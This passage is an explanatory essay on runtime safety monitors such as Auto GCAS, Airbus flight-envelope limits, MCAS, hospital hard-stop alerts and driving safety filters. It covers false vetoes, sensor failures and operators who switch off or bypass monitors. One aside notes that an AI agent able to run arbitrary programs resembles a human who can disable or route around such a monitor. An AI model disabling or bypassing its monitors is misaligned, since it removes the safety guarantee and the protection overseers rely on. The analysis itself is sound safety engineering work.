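The counts probably differ mainly because they were made at different times. The extra pilot in each row is presumably the second person in a two-seat aircraft. The table is only weak evidence that saves became rarer after 2021, because Galaor's figure matches the one on Lockheed Martin's undated page and may repeat it.

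Counting a save also means judging what would have happened without the system. The first pilot saved was conscious and pulled back on the stick during the recovery, reaching 7 g. Air Force Magazine reports that this brought the aircraft out 1,680 feet above the ground, about 1,300 feet higher than the system alone would have managed. Because the system activates late, it is more credible that the pilots it saves, even a conscious one, needed saving. At most 0.8 seconds should have remained when it acted in this case, which the magazine describes as too little time for a pilot to recover unaided.

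Auto GCAS reached the F-35 in 2019. Asia Times reported that by July 2020, 92% of the US Air Force and Air National Guard's F-35As had software capable of running it, but the system had not yet saved an F-35. The F-35 programme office expects it to prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the life of the fleet.

Other services have judged the record good enough to adopt similar systems. In Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025), the US Navy admits that the technology could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 crashes over the past two decades. The Marine Corps' older F/A-18s are getting a different design, which adds an automatic recovery to their existing warning system. Navy squadrons evaluated it at 177 test points and flew 16 flights over desert and mountains to check for false activations. In 2026 Aviation Week reported that the Navy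 would also fit Auto GCAS to its newer Super Hornets and Growlers. Israel announced in December 2026 that its F-16s would receive the system under a contract worth tens of millions of dollars.

### What the 98% refers to

Accounts of Auto GCAS often give it a reliability of 98%. Hobbs and colleagues use the figure without saying what it is a percentage of, but Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) write in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that the designers meant the system to prevent up to 98% of historical incidents. The figure is therefore a design goal, relative to past ground collisions in aircraft without Auto GCAS. If ground collisions cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, preventing 98% of the fatal collisions would prevent about 74% of all F-16 pilot deaths.

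This is a reasonable way to choose a design, but it does not measure the success rate in service. Calculating that rate would require knowing how many equipped aircraft got into a dive that would have ended in a crash, and how many of them crashed anyway. The counts from the laboratory and Lockheed Martin include only the saves, which is the same gap that Mapes found in the earlier study.

Even 12 recoveries in 12 such dives would be too few to confirm the figure. They would show with 95% confidence only that the system's success rate was above 78%. Supporting a rate of 98% at the same confidence level would take 149 recoveries without a failure. The 2010 tests produced many more recoveries than that, but the testers chose the dives and the pilots were awake.

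The best evidence would be the rate of ground collisions per flying hour before and after 2014, in equipped aircraft and in similar aircraft without the system. Kevin Price, a retired F-16 pilot who works on the programme, said in 2021 that Auto GCAS had "essentially solved the issue of ground collisions" in the Air Force's Block 40 and 50 F-16s. If he is right, the rate must have fallen sharply, but he is not an independent source and he gave no rate.

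A formal proof would cover every state in the safe set, including those no pilot has reached, but it would have to assume that errors in the map, the navigation and the predicted recovery stay within firm limits and that the pilot does not interrupt the manoeuvre. The service record includes real maps and instruments and pilots who are free to interfere, but it covers only the few dives that happened. Twelve saves are strong evidence that the system can prevent crashes, but much weaker evidence of how often it would fail.

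### Crashes that Auto GCAS cannot prevent

The requirements leave several situations in which an equipped aircraft could still hit the ground. The pilot may have turned the system off or interrupted a recovery. The aircraft may be landing, too slow, or at too high an angle of attack. A navigation fault may have disabled the protection. In any of these situations, the aircraft could crash even though the system met all its requirements.

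Ground collisions could also occur with the system working and switched on. A map of terrain heights may not show every mast or tree. In "min" mode, the smaller buffers leave less room for map errors. The recovery starts with less than a second to spare, so an aircraft that responds worse than the model predicts, perhaps because of damage, may not pull up in time.

Many crashes happen because the aircraft has no automatic recovery. An EA-18G Growler, a Navy jet based on the F/A-18, hit terrain near Mount Rainier in October 2024, killing both crew members. Growlers already had a system that warned the crew and gave instructions for avoiding the ground, but it could not fly the recovery. The investigation had not been released when Aviation Week reported on the accident a year later, so it is unclear whether Auto GCAS would have prevented the crash.

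### What pilots and engineers thought of it

Pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, so their trust in it mattered to the Air Force. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 experimental test pilots, who trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also valued its performance in tests, a manoeuvre that matched their own training, and two arrow-shaped marks (chevrons) on the cockpit display that move together to show that an automatic recovery is approaching.

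Niedober and colleagues also asked the pilots and 15 engineers how much automation they would accept, on a scale from 1 to 10. 65% of the pilots and 80% of the engineers chose level 7, at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the human what it did. Most of the pilots accepted a system that takes the controls without asking, provided that it waited until they would have acted themselves.

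These results come from people who had helped develop or test the system. Koltai and colleagues also studied 15 test pilots, apparently the same group, so the two papers hardly count as independent evidence. The pilots had worked with Auto GCAS for a median of two and a half years, and some said they had trusted it before flying it because they respected the team that built it. Pilots in ordinary squadrons don't know the engineers, and their first experience of the system may be an unexpected pull on the controls.

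Pilots can also trust Auto GCAS too much. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who believe it will always save them may fly more aggressively, and that the chevrons could help them do so by showing how close they are to the limit. The system's designers assumed that pilots would fly as they had before. If pilots changed their habits, the 98% estimate would become less reliable, because it is based on accidents from before pilots expected the aircraft to save itself.

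### Collisions between aircraft

Auto GCAS does not account for other aircraft. Midair collisions account for about 24% of F-16 losses, and Price put the long-run average at one F-16 a year. The research laboratory therefore developed a second monitor, the Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System (Auto ACAS), and then combined the two into the Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System (Auto ICAS).

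Avoiding another aircraft is harder than avoiding the ground because the other aircraft moves and has its own pilot. Auto ACAS chooses among nine manoeuvres. Seven combine a roll and a pull in different ways, one pushes the nose down to pass below the other aircraft, and one locks the controls so that a pilot already on a safe course cannot turn into danger. In the test version, the two aircraft exchanged data through pods that fighters often carry in training, and their computers coordinated which manoeuvre each would fly. Like Auto GCAS, Auto ACAS intervenes only at the last moment so that pilots can still practise close combat.

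The protection depends on both aircraft carrying compatible equipment. In July 2015 an F-16 on a training flight collided with a civilian Cessna, killing both people in the Cessna. A monitor that receives the other aircraft's position only over a military data link would not have detected the Cessna.

The lack of a suitable data link has also delayed the whole system. The laboratory demonstrated Auto ICAS in flight tests in 2017, but the link it used was unsuitable for service. In 2021 Burns said the system was ready for transition except that it still needed an operational link with enough speed and encryption. A joint programme with the United Kingdom was adapting the system to the F-35, with flight tests due in 2022. Price expected the same problem with that aircraft.

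The Pentagon has projected that the combined system, Auto ICAS, would save 18 aircraft and eight pilots by 2040 on the F-16 and F-35 alone. The research laboratory's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) describes the system as developed but names no squadron that uses it. In May 2026 the Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the ground system on its F-16s, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026). The installations that Israel and the US Navy announced later that year are for ground collision avoidance only.

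## What happens when a monitor blocks a command that was right?

A monitor seldom has certain evidence that a command is harmful. Its readings may be wrong and its rule may not fit the case, so the most it can have is some probability p that the command would do harm. Let M be the cost of a missed violation and F the cost of a false veto. On average, blocking the command is better when pM, the expected cost of letting it through, is more than (1 − p)F, the expected cost of blocking it. That is the case when

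p > F/(F + M).

If closing a lift door on someone is 100,000 times as bad as a short delay, the door should reopen whenever the chance that someone is in the way exceeds about 1 in 100,000. A false veto also leaves the lift safely stopped with its door open. An airliner in flight has no equivalent safe state, and overriding a pilot who is right may cause a crash. If a false veto would do as much harm as letting a wrong command through, the monitor should act only when the pilot is more likely to be wrong than right.

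Dangerous commands are also rare in a cockpit, which makes false vetoes a larger share of all vetoes. Suppose pilots are about to lose control on 1 flight in 100,000. A monitor catches 999 in 1,000 of these cases and intervenes wrongly on 1 in 10,000 of the other flights. Over 10 million flights, it would prevent about 100 losses of control and make about 1,000 false vetoes. If one false veto in ten led to a crash, the monitor would cause about as many crashes as it prevented. Auto GCAS reduces false vetoes by waiting until an alert pilot would already have pulled up, but airliner designers have had to find other ways to limit them.

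### Limits that hold and limits that yield

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers sit between the pilot's controls and the moving surfaces on the wings and tail, so designers can choose how the computers respond to a dangerous command. Airbus chose limits that the pilot cannot exceed in normal operation. BFU (2015), an interim report by Germany's accident investigators, describes the limit on angle of attack, which can stall the wing if it grows too large. The computers use two thresholds, AlphaProt and AlphaMax. Beyond AlphaProt, the position of the sidestick sets the angle of attack. If the pilot lets go of the stick, the computers bring the angle back to AlphaProt. If the pilot pulls the stick all the way back, they let the angle reach AlphaMax but go no higher.

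These protections are complete only in "normal law", the computers' usual mode. After certain faults, the system drops to "alternate law", which keeps some of the protections, or to "direct law", which has none.

Boeing's fly-by-wire airliners, beginning with the 777, have limits that pilots can override by applying more force. If a 777 pilot banks beyond 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back towards level. This resistance warns the pilot, who can still bank further by continuing to push against it.

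Supporters of the Airbus design argue that frightened pilots pull hard, and that a limit that yields to force would give way when they do. With a firm limit, a pilot who sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick fully back at once and get nearly the best climb the wing can give, without having to judge how close the wing is to stalling. Boeing's defenders reply that designers cannot foresee every emergency, so the pilot, who can see the situation, should have final authority. They often cite China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 that fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. Its crew pulled out at around 5 g, twice the load the designers had allowed for, and landed the damaged aircraft with nearly everyone unhurt. An Airbus would have held them to 2.5 g, but its protections might also have prevented the dive.

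One such case cannot settle the argument. The two designs differ more clearly in how they depend on their data. The Airbus limit covers every command a pilot can give, provided the computers have the right angle of attack. A determined pilot can override the Boeing limit, so it guarantees less protection but also does less harm when the data are wrong.

### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet in clear weather when its nose suddenly dropped. The captain immediately pulled back on the sidestick, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. Almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA, 7 October 2008* (2011), reports that at least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously.

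The A330 has three units that supply the angle of attack along with other flight data. Two minutes before the drop, unit 1 had begun sending brief false values, or spikes, labelled as valid. It was probably attaching the value of one quantity to the label of another. The flight computers were designed to cope with a bad unit. They normally averaged the angles from units 1 and 2 and used unit 3 as a check. If unit 1 or 2 strayed from the others, the computers ignored both for 1.2 seconds and used the last good value. After that, however, they accepted the next values without checking them.

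This worked unless a second spike was present at exactly that moment. On Flight 72, there was a second spike of 50.6 degrees. The computers averaged it with the good reading from unit 2, got an angle of attack of 26 degrees, and commanded the elevators, the tail surfaces that pitch the aircraft, to move 10 degrees nose-down.

That command would have been right for an aircraft actually flying at 26 degrees. The rule was sound and the correction did what its designers intended, but the premise that the monitor has the true state of the plant was false.

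The false command lasted less than two seconds, after which the captain's input took effect. The aircraft lost 690 feet. A second, milder drop followed within three minutes, and the computers then switched to alternate law. The crew could have prevented both drops by switching off the air data from unit 1, but they received no message telling them to, and the ATSB judged that nobody could reasonably have expected them to work it out in two minutes. The crew diverted to the nearest suitable airport.

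Airbus had introduced the flaw in 1991 or 1992, while correcting another problem found in flight tests. Its safety assessment had identified the danger of a false high angle causing a dive, but not this way it could happen. In 28 million flight hours, the flaw affected an aircraft's path once, a rate of about 0.36 per 10 million hours. The bureau considers this acceptable for a "hazardous" failure, for which the nominal ceiling is one per 10 million hours. But a single event can't establish that the true rate was below that ceiling, because the 95% upper confidence limit is about 1.7 per 10 million hours.

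Airbus removed the 1.2-second rule, and the new software rejects a unit for the rest of the flight if its angle-of-attack data is inconsistent. Crews had a new procedure to use until that software was ready. When the fault occurred on another Qantas A330 in December 2008, the pilots switched off the unit's air data after 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not dive.

### The A321 from Bilbao

Flight 72 was affected by bad data from one source despite two good ones, whereas on a Lufthansa A321 that left Bilbao on 5 November 2014, two bad sources gave matching readings. According to BFU, the vanes that measure the angle of attack for units 1 and 2 froze in place during the climb, at an outside temperature of −35°C. From then on, the computers used a constant angle of attack of 4.5 degrees.

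At first this did no harm, because 4.5 degrees was below AlphaProt. But AlphaProt falls as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound. At Mach 0.675 it was 4.2 degrees, so the computers registered the aircraft as 0.3 degrees over the threshold. The co-pilot noticed something odd about the speed display and disconnected the autopilot. The protection then took effect and lowered the nose.

With working vanes, lowering the nose reduces the measured angle, and the protection then reduces its nose-down command. On this flight the reading could not change, so the command continued. The co-pilot pulled the stick as far as three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. The commander took over, pulled the stick fully back and levelled off at 27,000 feet, then had to hold it more than halfway back to stay there.

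Full back stick worked because it commanded AlphaMax, which was still above the frozen reading of 4.5 degrees. AlphaMax falls as the Mach number rises, so at a high enough speed it would have dropped below that reading, and no sidestick input would have stopped the descent. Airbus warned operators of this possibility a month later.

Comparing all three sources made matters worse. About a minute after the autopilot was off, the computers rejected unit 3, the only one with a correct reading, because it disagreed with the other two. The crew exchanged text messages with technicians on the ground, who first suggested switching off unit 3 as well, but that changed nothing. At 8:59, some 55 minutes after the dive began, the crew switched off unit 2. This dropped the system to alternate law and ended the protection, and the aircraft flew normally again.

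Three sensors protect against one failure on the assumption that they fail independently, but two of these failed from the same cause. The US Department of Transportation's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* attributes the jam to water freezing around the vanes, which would explain why the German investigators found no defect in them later. Airbus told crews to switch off two of the three units if this happened again, and the European regulator made the procedure mandatory the next day. A later rule from the US Department of Transportation required airlines to replace certain sensors and to inspect and heat-test others.

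The same kind of failure can also make a monitor miss a violation. The Flight Safety Foundation describes an A320 that took off from Perpignan, France, in 2008, three days after a rinse had left water inside two of its angle-of-attack sensors. The water froze, and the sensors' vanes stuck at a low angle. When the crew slowed down to test the stall protection, it did not activate. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing all seven people on board.

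### Why MCAS was not a safety monitor

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) of the Boeing 737 MAX also overrode pilots because of false angle-of-attack data, and it contributed to two crashes. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing all 157.

According to FAA (2020), the US regulator's review of the 737 MAX, MCAS was meant to correct the feel of the control column. The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward, and near a stall they made the column feel lighter than the regulations allow. MCAS restored the feel by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. This is a more modest purpose than preventing stalls, although MCAS is sometimes described as an anti-stall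 system, similar to the Airbus protections.

It therefore lacked the parts a Simplex proof depends on. It did not test the pilot's command against a safe set, and nobody had shown that its own commands would keep the aircraft in one. The amount it turned the stabiliser on each activation did not depend on the stabiliser's current position. The pilot could still control the aircraft with the column alone after one activation, but not after several combined. The induction step fails here because it has to hold from every state the previous step can reach.

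MCAS could activate repeatedly because it reset each time a pilot used the electric trim switch to turn the stabiliser back. Five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS pushed the nose down again if the false reading persisted. It took that reading from only one of the aircraft's two sensors.

Boeing's safety argument relied on the pilots to correct a malfunction, which in effect made them the backup controller. AirInsight, an aviation consultancy, reports that the assessment assumed they would respond correctly within three seconds. Boeing expected pilots to pull back on the column and then trim away the force. FlightGlobal's *Boeing wrongly assumed pilots would quickly trim out MCAS* describes this prediction as incorrect. Neither the pilots' manuals nor their training mentioned the system they were supposed to correct, so they had never heard of it.

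*Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (KNKT, 2019), from Indonesia's transport safety committee, compares two crews who flew the same Lion Air aircraft with the same fault on consecutive flights. A replacement sensor on the left side was miscalibrated, and its readings differed from the right sensor's by about 21 degrees. On the first flight the aircraft kept pitching down, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit warned the crew that it was diving. The captain cut the power to the stabiliser's electric trim. When he switched it back on during a checklist, the nose dropped again, so he switched it off and the crew trimmed the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight. But after landing he did not report the runaway stabiliser or the use of the cut-out switches.

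The captain on the next morning's flight countered each activation with enough nose-up trim to hold the altitude, but when he handed over the controls he did not tell the first officer how much trimming this took. MCAS then moved the trim from 5.4 units to 3.4 in eight seconds, and the first officer restored only 0.2 of a unit. MCAS kept activating, and by the end the first officer was pulling on the column with up to 103 pounds of force and the aircraft was still descending. An alert that the two sensors disagreed should have been standard on every MAX, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not bought.

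After this crash the FAA ordered crews to follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Ethiopia's investigators reported in 2019 that the second crew cut the power to the trim, but could not turn the stabiliser by hand at the speed they had reached. The flight recorder then shows electric trim inputs and another MCAS activation, so the power must have been on again.

Boeing made three main changes to MCAS. It now compares both sensors and does nothing if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, acts only once each time the angle of attack rises, and stops before the stabiliser reaches a position where the column could no longer control the aircraft. A separate monitor compares the commands of the two flight control computers and shuts down faulty stabiliser movements. The stabiliser limit and this monitor are much closer to the runtime monitors described earlier than MCAS was, and the commands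 they guard against come from the aircraft's own software. Boeing also says in *737 Updates* that pilots can override MCAS at any time. In principle, they could already do so before the crashes by using the cut-out switches.

### A nearly hard stop on a drug combination

In the airliner cases the data were wrong. A hospital trial showed that a false veto can also come from correct data and a rule that leaves something out. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom et al., 2010) studied the combination of warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which strengthens warfarin's effect and can thereby cause dangerous bleeding.

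The trial randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two teaching hospitals in Philadelphia to a control group or to a group whose orders for the combination met a nearly hard stop. A response counted as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57%) in the nearly hard stop group, compared with 20 of 148 cases (14%) in the control group. Clinicians reordered the drug after the other 43% of alerts, which they could do because the stop was not absolute.

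That is a very large effect for a prescribing alert. In another trial, Strom's group tested an alert about warfarin and common painkillers that required a response but let the clinician proceed. It did no better than a standard passive warning.

Even so, the hard-stop trial ended early, after six months, because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately. Two had to wait for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. For these patients the combination was the right choice despite its risk. The designers had in effect treated delaying the drug as the safe backup action, but delay is unsafe for someone with a serious infection or a forming clot.

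It is harder to say whether the block did more harm than good overall, because the trial measured orders, not bleeding. If clinicians in the first group had behaved like the control group, about 85 more of the 194 alerts would have ended in a repeat order, or roughly 21 avoided orders for each delayed patient. The block would therefore have been worthwhile if more than about 1 in 21 of those orders would have led to harm as serious as the delays. The trial data can't show whether they would have, and the researchers could hardly have continued the trial to find out while patients were missing urgent treatment.

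A later review, *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers and colleagues, 2018), found that most studies of hard stops reported better prescribing or better patient outcomes. The few direct comparisons mostly favoured hard stops over soft warnings. The review also found delayed care and clinicians who worked around the block, and many studies did not look for such effects. A hospital that counts only the orders its hard stops prevent will therefore tend to overrate them.

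### Would better sensors have solved the problem?

The airliner cases are partly a reason to install more and better instruments rather than to weaken monitors, but the remedy depends on what failed.

| Case | What failed | Comparing the existing sensors | Checking against other instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qantas 72 | One of three units sent spikes | Would have prevented it, if the computers had used the median | Very probably would have prevented it |
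| A321 from Bilbao | Two of three vanes froze at similar angles | Rejected the good sensor | Probably would have prevented it |
| 737 MAX crashes | MCAS relied on one false reading | Would have prevented MCAS from acting | Probably would have prevented it |
| Hospital trial | The rule left out patients who needed both drugs | No help | No help |

The reply is strongest for the 737 MAX. The aircraft already had a second sensor, and on the Lion Air flight the two sensors' readings differed by 21 degrees, almost four times the limit at which the new software disables MCAS.

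Flight 72 had enough sensors but needed a better way of combining their readings. If only one of three readings is wrong, the median lies between the two good ones, however large the spike. The A330's computers used the median for most quantities, but Airbus had them average two of the angle-of-attack readings instead because the positions of those sensors on the aircraft caused aerodynamic problems.

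Whatever froze two of the A321's vanes could have frozen three, so neither taking the median reading nor adding a fourth vane of the same type would have been dependable. A different kind of measurement would have helped more. In steady flight, the angle of attack is roughly the nose's angle minus the flight path's angle. During the dive, the nose was 3.5 degrees below the horizon, and a descent of 4,000 feet per minute at around 420 knots means a path about 5.4 degrees below it. The true angle of attack was therefore about 2 degrees, less than half the frozen reading. The ATSB lists a comparison of this kind among the features that could have caught the fault on Flight 72. European regulators pressed for something similar on the MAX. Aviation Week's *FAA Approves 737 MAX Changes; Focus Shifts To Other Regulators* reports that Boeing agreed to add a third source, probably calculated from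 other instruments, to the 737-10.

Such checks still cover only the failures that somebody foresaw. The type of unit that failed on Flight 72 had produced this fault three times in 128 million operating hours, and neither its manufacturer nor Airbus had anticipated it. A margin for sensor error would not have covered it, because a 50-degree spike would exceed any limit that left the aircraft flyable.

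Even a check that finds the fault has a drawback if it switches the protection off, as in Auto GCAS. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed probes of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic. The computers detected that the speeds disagreed and, as designed, switched to alternate law, a control mode without the stall protection. One of the pilots then pulled the nose up and held it there. The aircraft stalled and fell into the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

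## What remains of the guarantee when the party vetoed is a human?

The mathematics of a runtime monitor does not change when a human gives the commands. Hobbs and colleagues describe the monitor as a function with two inputs, the state of the plant x and the desired command u_des, and one output, the command u_act that the plant receives. The guarantee then has this form:

For every state x in the safe set and every possible command u_des, applying u_act leaves the plant in the safe set.

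This statement holds for every value of u_des, and the human's only role in it is to supply that value. In the example of the car driving towards a wall, it therefore holds whether the driver is alert, drunk or trying to crash.

The proof holds only if the monitor stays on and nothing bypasses it, but a human operator in a cockpit or at a trading desk may be able to turn it off or bypass it.

### Where humans differ from learned controllers

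| What engineers assume | What a human can do | What a learned controller can do |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor stays on | Switch it off or interrupt a correction | Nothing, unless its outputs reach the switch |
| Every command passes through the monitor | Use a control that the monitor does not guard | Nothing, if engineers route all its outputs through the monitor |
| The margins stay the same | Select a weaker mode | Nothing, unless designers let it select modes |
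| The rule and the readings are right | Know that they are wrong | Sometimes have better data than the monitor |
| Accident records from before the monitor still apply | Take more risks or lose skill | Change only while it is still learning |

Switching off the monitor near the edge of the safe set ends the guarantee almost at once. With the car 1.25 metres from the wall at 1.5 metres per second, the margin h is 0.25. A driver who switches off the monitor there and applies full throttle leaves the safe set after 0.04 seconds, and no braking can then prevent the crash. Interrupting a correction can be just as dangerous, because the induction needs the backup controller to stay in charge for as long as the monitor calls for it. Auto GCAS lets pilots do both. A neural network that outputs only steering, throttle and brake can do neither. (An AI agent that can run any program on a computer is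 closer to the human case.)

A person can also act through a channel that the monitor does not guard. The morphine pump that Sha describes can limit the drug it delivers, but it cannot stop a visitor from giving the patient sleeping pills. Engineers can miss a channel even within a single machine. Carsten (2018) describes a trial in which Transport for London fitted buses with a speed limiter that drivers could override only in an emergency. The limiter prevented buses from accelerating past the speed limit and improved compliance, but it worked less well downhill, presumably because gravity can speed up a bus without the accelerator. To restore the proof, engineers would have to route the unguarded input through the monitor or treat it as a disturbance with a known limit.

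If the operator can choose among several modes, engineers can prove a guarantee for each, but they can promise only what holds in the weakest mode, such as the "min" mode of Auto GCAS.

The case is harder when the operator has information that the monitor lacks, because the operator may then be right to resist a veto, as the false vetoes in airliners and hospitals show. If the monitor's readings are correct, the proof still holds, but obeying the rule no longer prevents harm. The monitor cannot distinguish this operator from one who has made a mistake, since both give a command that its rule forbids. A learned controller may also have better information than its monitor, as when a self-driving car's neural network can locate lanes and the monitor cannot. Engineers can at least list the data that the network receives, but not everything a pilot might notice through the window.

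The proof still holds when the operator's behaviour changes, because it covers even the most reckless commands. But such changes affect the estimates that engineers make from past accidents, and they matter whenever the monitor is off or fails. Learning programs can also come to depend on a monitor. A reinforcement-learning agent that receives the reward for its shield's corrections may never learn to avoid unsafe actions by itself.

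### How an off switch changes the numbers

Suppose a monitor prevents a fraction r of collisions when it is on, and operators have it off in a fraction q of the cases that would otherwise end in a collision. The fraction of collisions that still occur is

1 − r(1 − q).

The following table is an illustration with invented values of q, not a measurement of any system.

| Dangerous cases with the monitor off | Collisions that remain if r = 98% | Collisions that remain if r = 100% |
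|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| 5% | 6.9% | 5% |
| 20% | 21.6% | 20% |

The number of remaining collisions more than triples when the monitor is off in only 5% of dangerous cases. The last column shows that a better monitor would hardly help once operators have it off in 20% of dangerous cases. Making it perfect would lower the collision rate by only 1.6 percentage points, while persuading half of those operators to leave it on would lower the rate by almost 10.

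The fraction q is a share of dangerous cases, which can differ greatly from the share of hours of use. If one driver in ten switches the monitor off and these drivers encounter dangerous cases at the average rate, 11.8% of collisions remain. If the same drivers account for 30% of the dangerous cases, 31.4% remain.

A British trial of speed limiters suggests that the second situation is the more realistic. *Overall Field Trial Results* (Lai, Chorlton and Carsten, 2007) reports on 79 people who each drove a car fitted with a limiter for up to six months. The car used a map of speed limits to reduce the throttle at the limit, and it braked if the speed went more than 2% over. Drivers could override the limiter by pressing a button on the steering wheel or pushing the accelerator to the floor. The researchers found a general tendency for "those who need it most to use it least". Overriding was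 more common among young drivers than older ones, among men than women, and among people who had said beforehand that they intended to speed than among those who had not.

These volunteers at least had the device on by default. Özkan, Rowe and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing drivers' intentions to use Intelligent speed Assistance*, cite an earlier finding that 30% of drivers whose cars have such a system report almost never using it. They showed a leaflet and a short animation about speed limiters to about half of 1,029 drivers who did not have one. Those drivers reported a stronger intention to use the device than a comparison group did, and the difference remained a month later. The trial measured only what people said they would do in an imagined car, so it cannot show how far such a leaflet would reduce q.

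### Should the operator have a switch?

The first argument for an off switch is that any monitor can issue false vetoes, because its sensors or its rule can be wrong. The operator may be the only one who can see this in time. The Lufthansa crew over Spain regained normal control only by switching off the source of the faulty air data that was triggering the aircraft's protection. A designer who removes every way of doing this is assuming that no such fault will occur.

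A switch also affects whether people accept the monitor. Hobbs and colleagues note that people tend to assume at first that a machine is perfect, then quickly lose trust when it makes an error. Someone who cannot turn off a device they distrust may refuse to buy it, disconnect it or work around it. Özkan and colleagues used the override as a selling point, telling drivers that it kept them in control.

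The case against letting operators switch off the monitor starts from the arithmetic above. Suppose 100 situations would end in a collision without the monitor. If operators have it off in 5% of them, the switch adds about 4.9 collisions. It is worth having only if it lets operators avoid at least as many equally serious accidents that false vetoes would have caused. That is hard to achieve when the monitor makes very few false vetoes. Operators may also use the switch badly, since the stress, fatigue or overconfidence that leads to a dangerous command can lead to a bad decision about the monitor.

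The case against giving the operator an off switch is much stronger when the operator intends harm. The proof covers malicious commands as well as mistaken ones, which is one of its main attractions over training and warnings. That advantage disappears if a malicious operator controls the switch. Averages such as q = 5% are irrelevant here, because this operator will turn the monitor off every time. Removing the switch forces the operator to look for an unguarded channel, though a determined one may find it.

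US regulation largely prohibits an off switch for automatic emergency braking in cars. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires most cars built from September 2029 to brake automatically when a collision is imminent. Manufacturers may not provide a control that stops the system from meeting the required performance, which rules out weak modes as well as an off switch. The standard makes exceptions for police vehicles, towing and low-range four-wheel drive, and for cases where another system on the vehicle would interfere with the braking. The system must usually return to its default mode each time the driver starts the car, so that turning it off once does not disable it for years.

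The standard also limits false vetoes. In one test, the car drives over a steel plate like those road crews use to cover trenches, and the system must not add braking of 0.25 g or more. This limit is sensible because people who cannot turn a monitor off need more protection from its errors. But the tests cover only the situations that regulators thought to include.

Designers could also give the switch to somebody else, so that a pharmacist could release a blocked prescription or a supervisor a blocked payment. This protects against one malicious or careless person, but not against two who work together or a supervisor who approves everything. Asking a second person also takes time. Auto GCAS acts with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, so nobody on the ground could judge whether a pilot had a good reason to interrupt it.

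Where to put the switch therefore depends on how much harm a false veto does and how quickly someone must correct it. If a blocked command can wait and leaves the system in a harmless state, as with most payments, there is little reason to let operators override the monitor on their own. If a false veto could kill the operator within seconds, there is good reason to keep the switch within reach, but the designers then have to accept a weaker guarantee.

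### A safety filter tested on 83 drivers

People have less reason to switch off a monitor that does not annoy them. In 2025 researchers at Princeton University and the Toyota Research Institute tested whether the form of the correction makes a difference. For *Safety with Agency*, 83 people used a steering wheel and pedals to drive a simulated racing car around the Silverstone circuit against one slower opponent. The rules were to stay on the track and not hit the other car.

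The researchers divided the drivers into three groups of similar experience:

- 29 drivers had a last-moment override. It let them do anything until the estimated safety margin reached zero, then replaced their steering, throttle and brake commands with those of a fallback controller.
- 29 drivers had a smooth filter. It required the margin after each update to be at least 70% of the margin before it, and changed the driver's command only as far as needed to achieve this.
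- 25 drivers had no assistance.

Both filters used the same neural network to estimate the margin, so the comparison isolates how they intervened. The smooth filter was still fairly permissive. It updated 30 times a second, so the margin could fall by about two-thirds in a tenth of a second. Arrows on the screen showed how the active filter was changing the driver's commands.

Everyone drove for five minutes without help, then for ten minutes with their group's filter or none, then for another five minutes without help. Before the middle session, the researchers told all the drivers, including the unassisted group, that they might receive help from an AI. This controlled for any effect that believing in an assistant might have on how people drove or felt.

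| | Last-moment override | Smooth filter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of driving time with an intervention | 19.7% | 30.3% |
| Average size of the change to the driver's command | 0.305 | 0.184 |

The size of an intervention is the distance between the driver's command and the one the car received, where steering, throttle and brake each range from −1 to 1. The smooth filter intervened about 50% more often than the override but made smaller changes. If the average sizes cover only the moments of intervention, which the paper does not make entirely clear, multiplying frequency by size gives 0.056 for the smooth filter and 0.060 for the override, so the two took away almost the same amount of control overall.

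Drivers with the smooth filter reported a significantly stronger sense of control than those with the override, who felt less in control than they had in their first, unassisted session. The smooth-filter group was also more satisfied than either of the other groups. The unassisted drivers felt most in control, but their lead over the smooth-filter group was not statistically significant. The paper concludes that the smooth filter does not compromise the driver's control, but groups of 25 to 29 people are too small to rule out a modest loss.

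The drivers also rated how trustworthy their assistant was. The smooth filter scored significantly higher than the imaginary assistant of the unassisted group, but the last-moment override did not.

Drivers with the smooth filter also had almost no failures. They left the track significantly less often than unassisted drivers and had fewer collisions with the other car, though the difference in collisions was not significant. They did slightly better than drivers with the last-moment override, but again the difference was not significant. The best-supported finding is that the smooth filter was safer than no filter and more pleasant than the override, with no sign of being less safe than the override.

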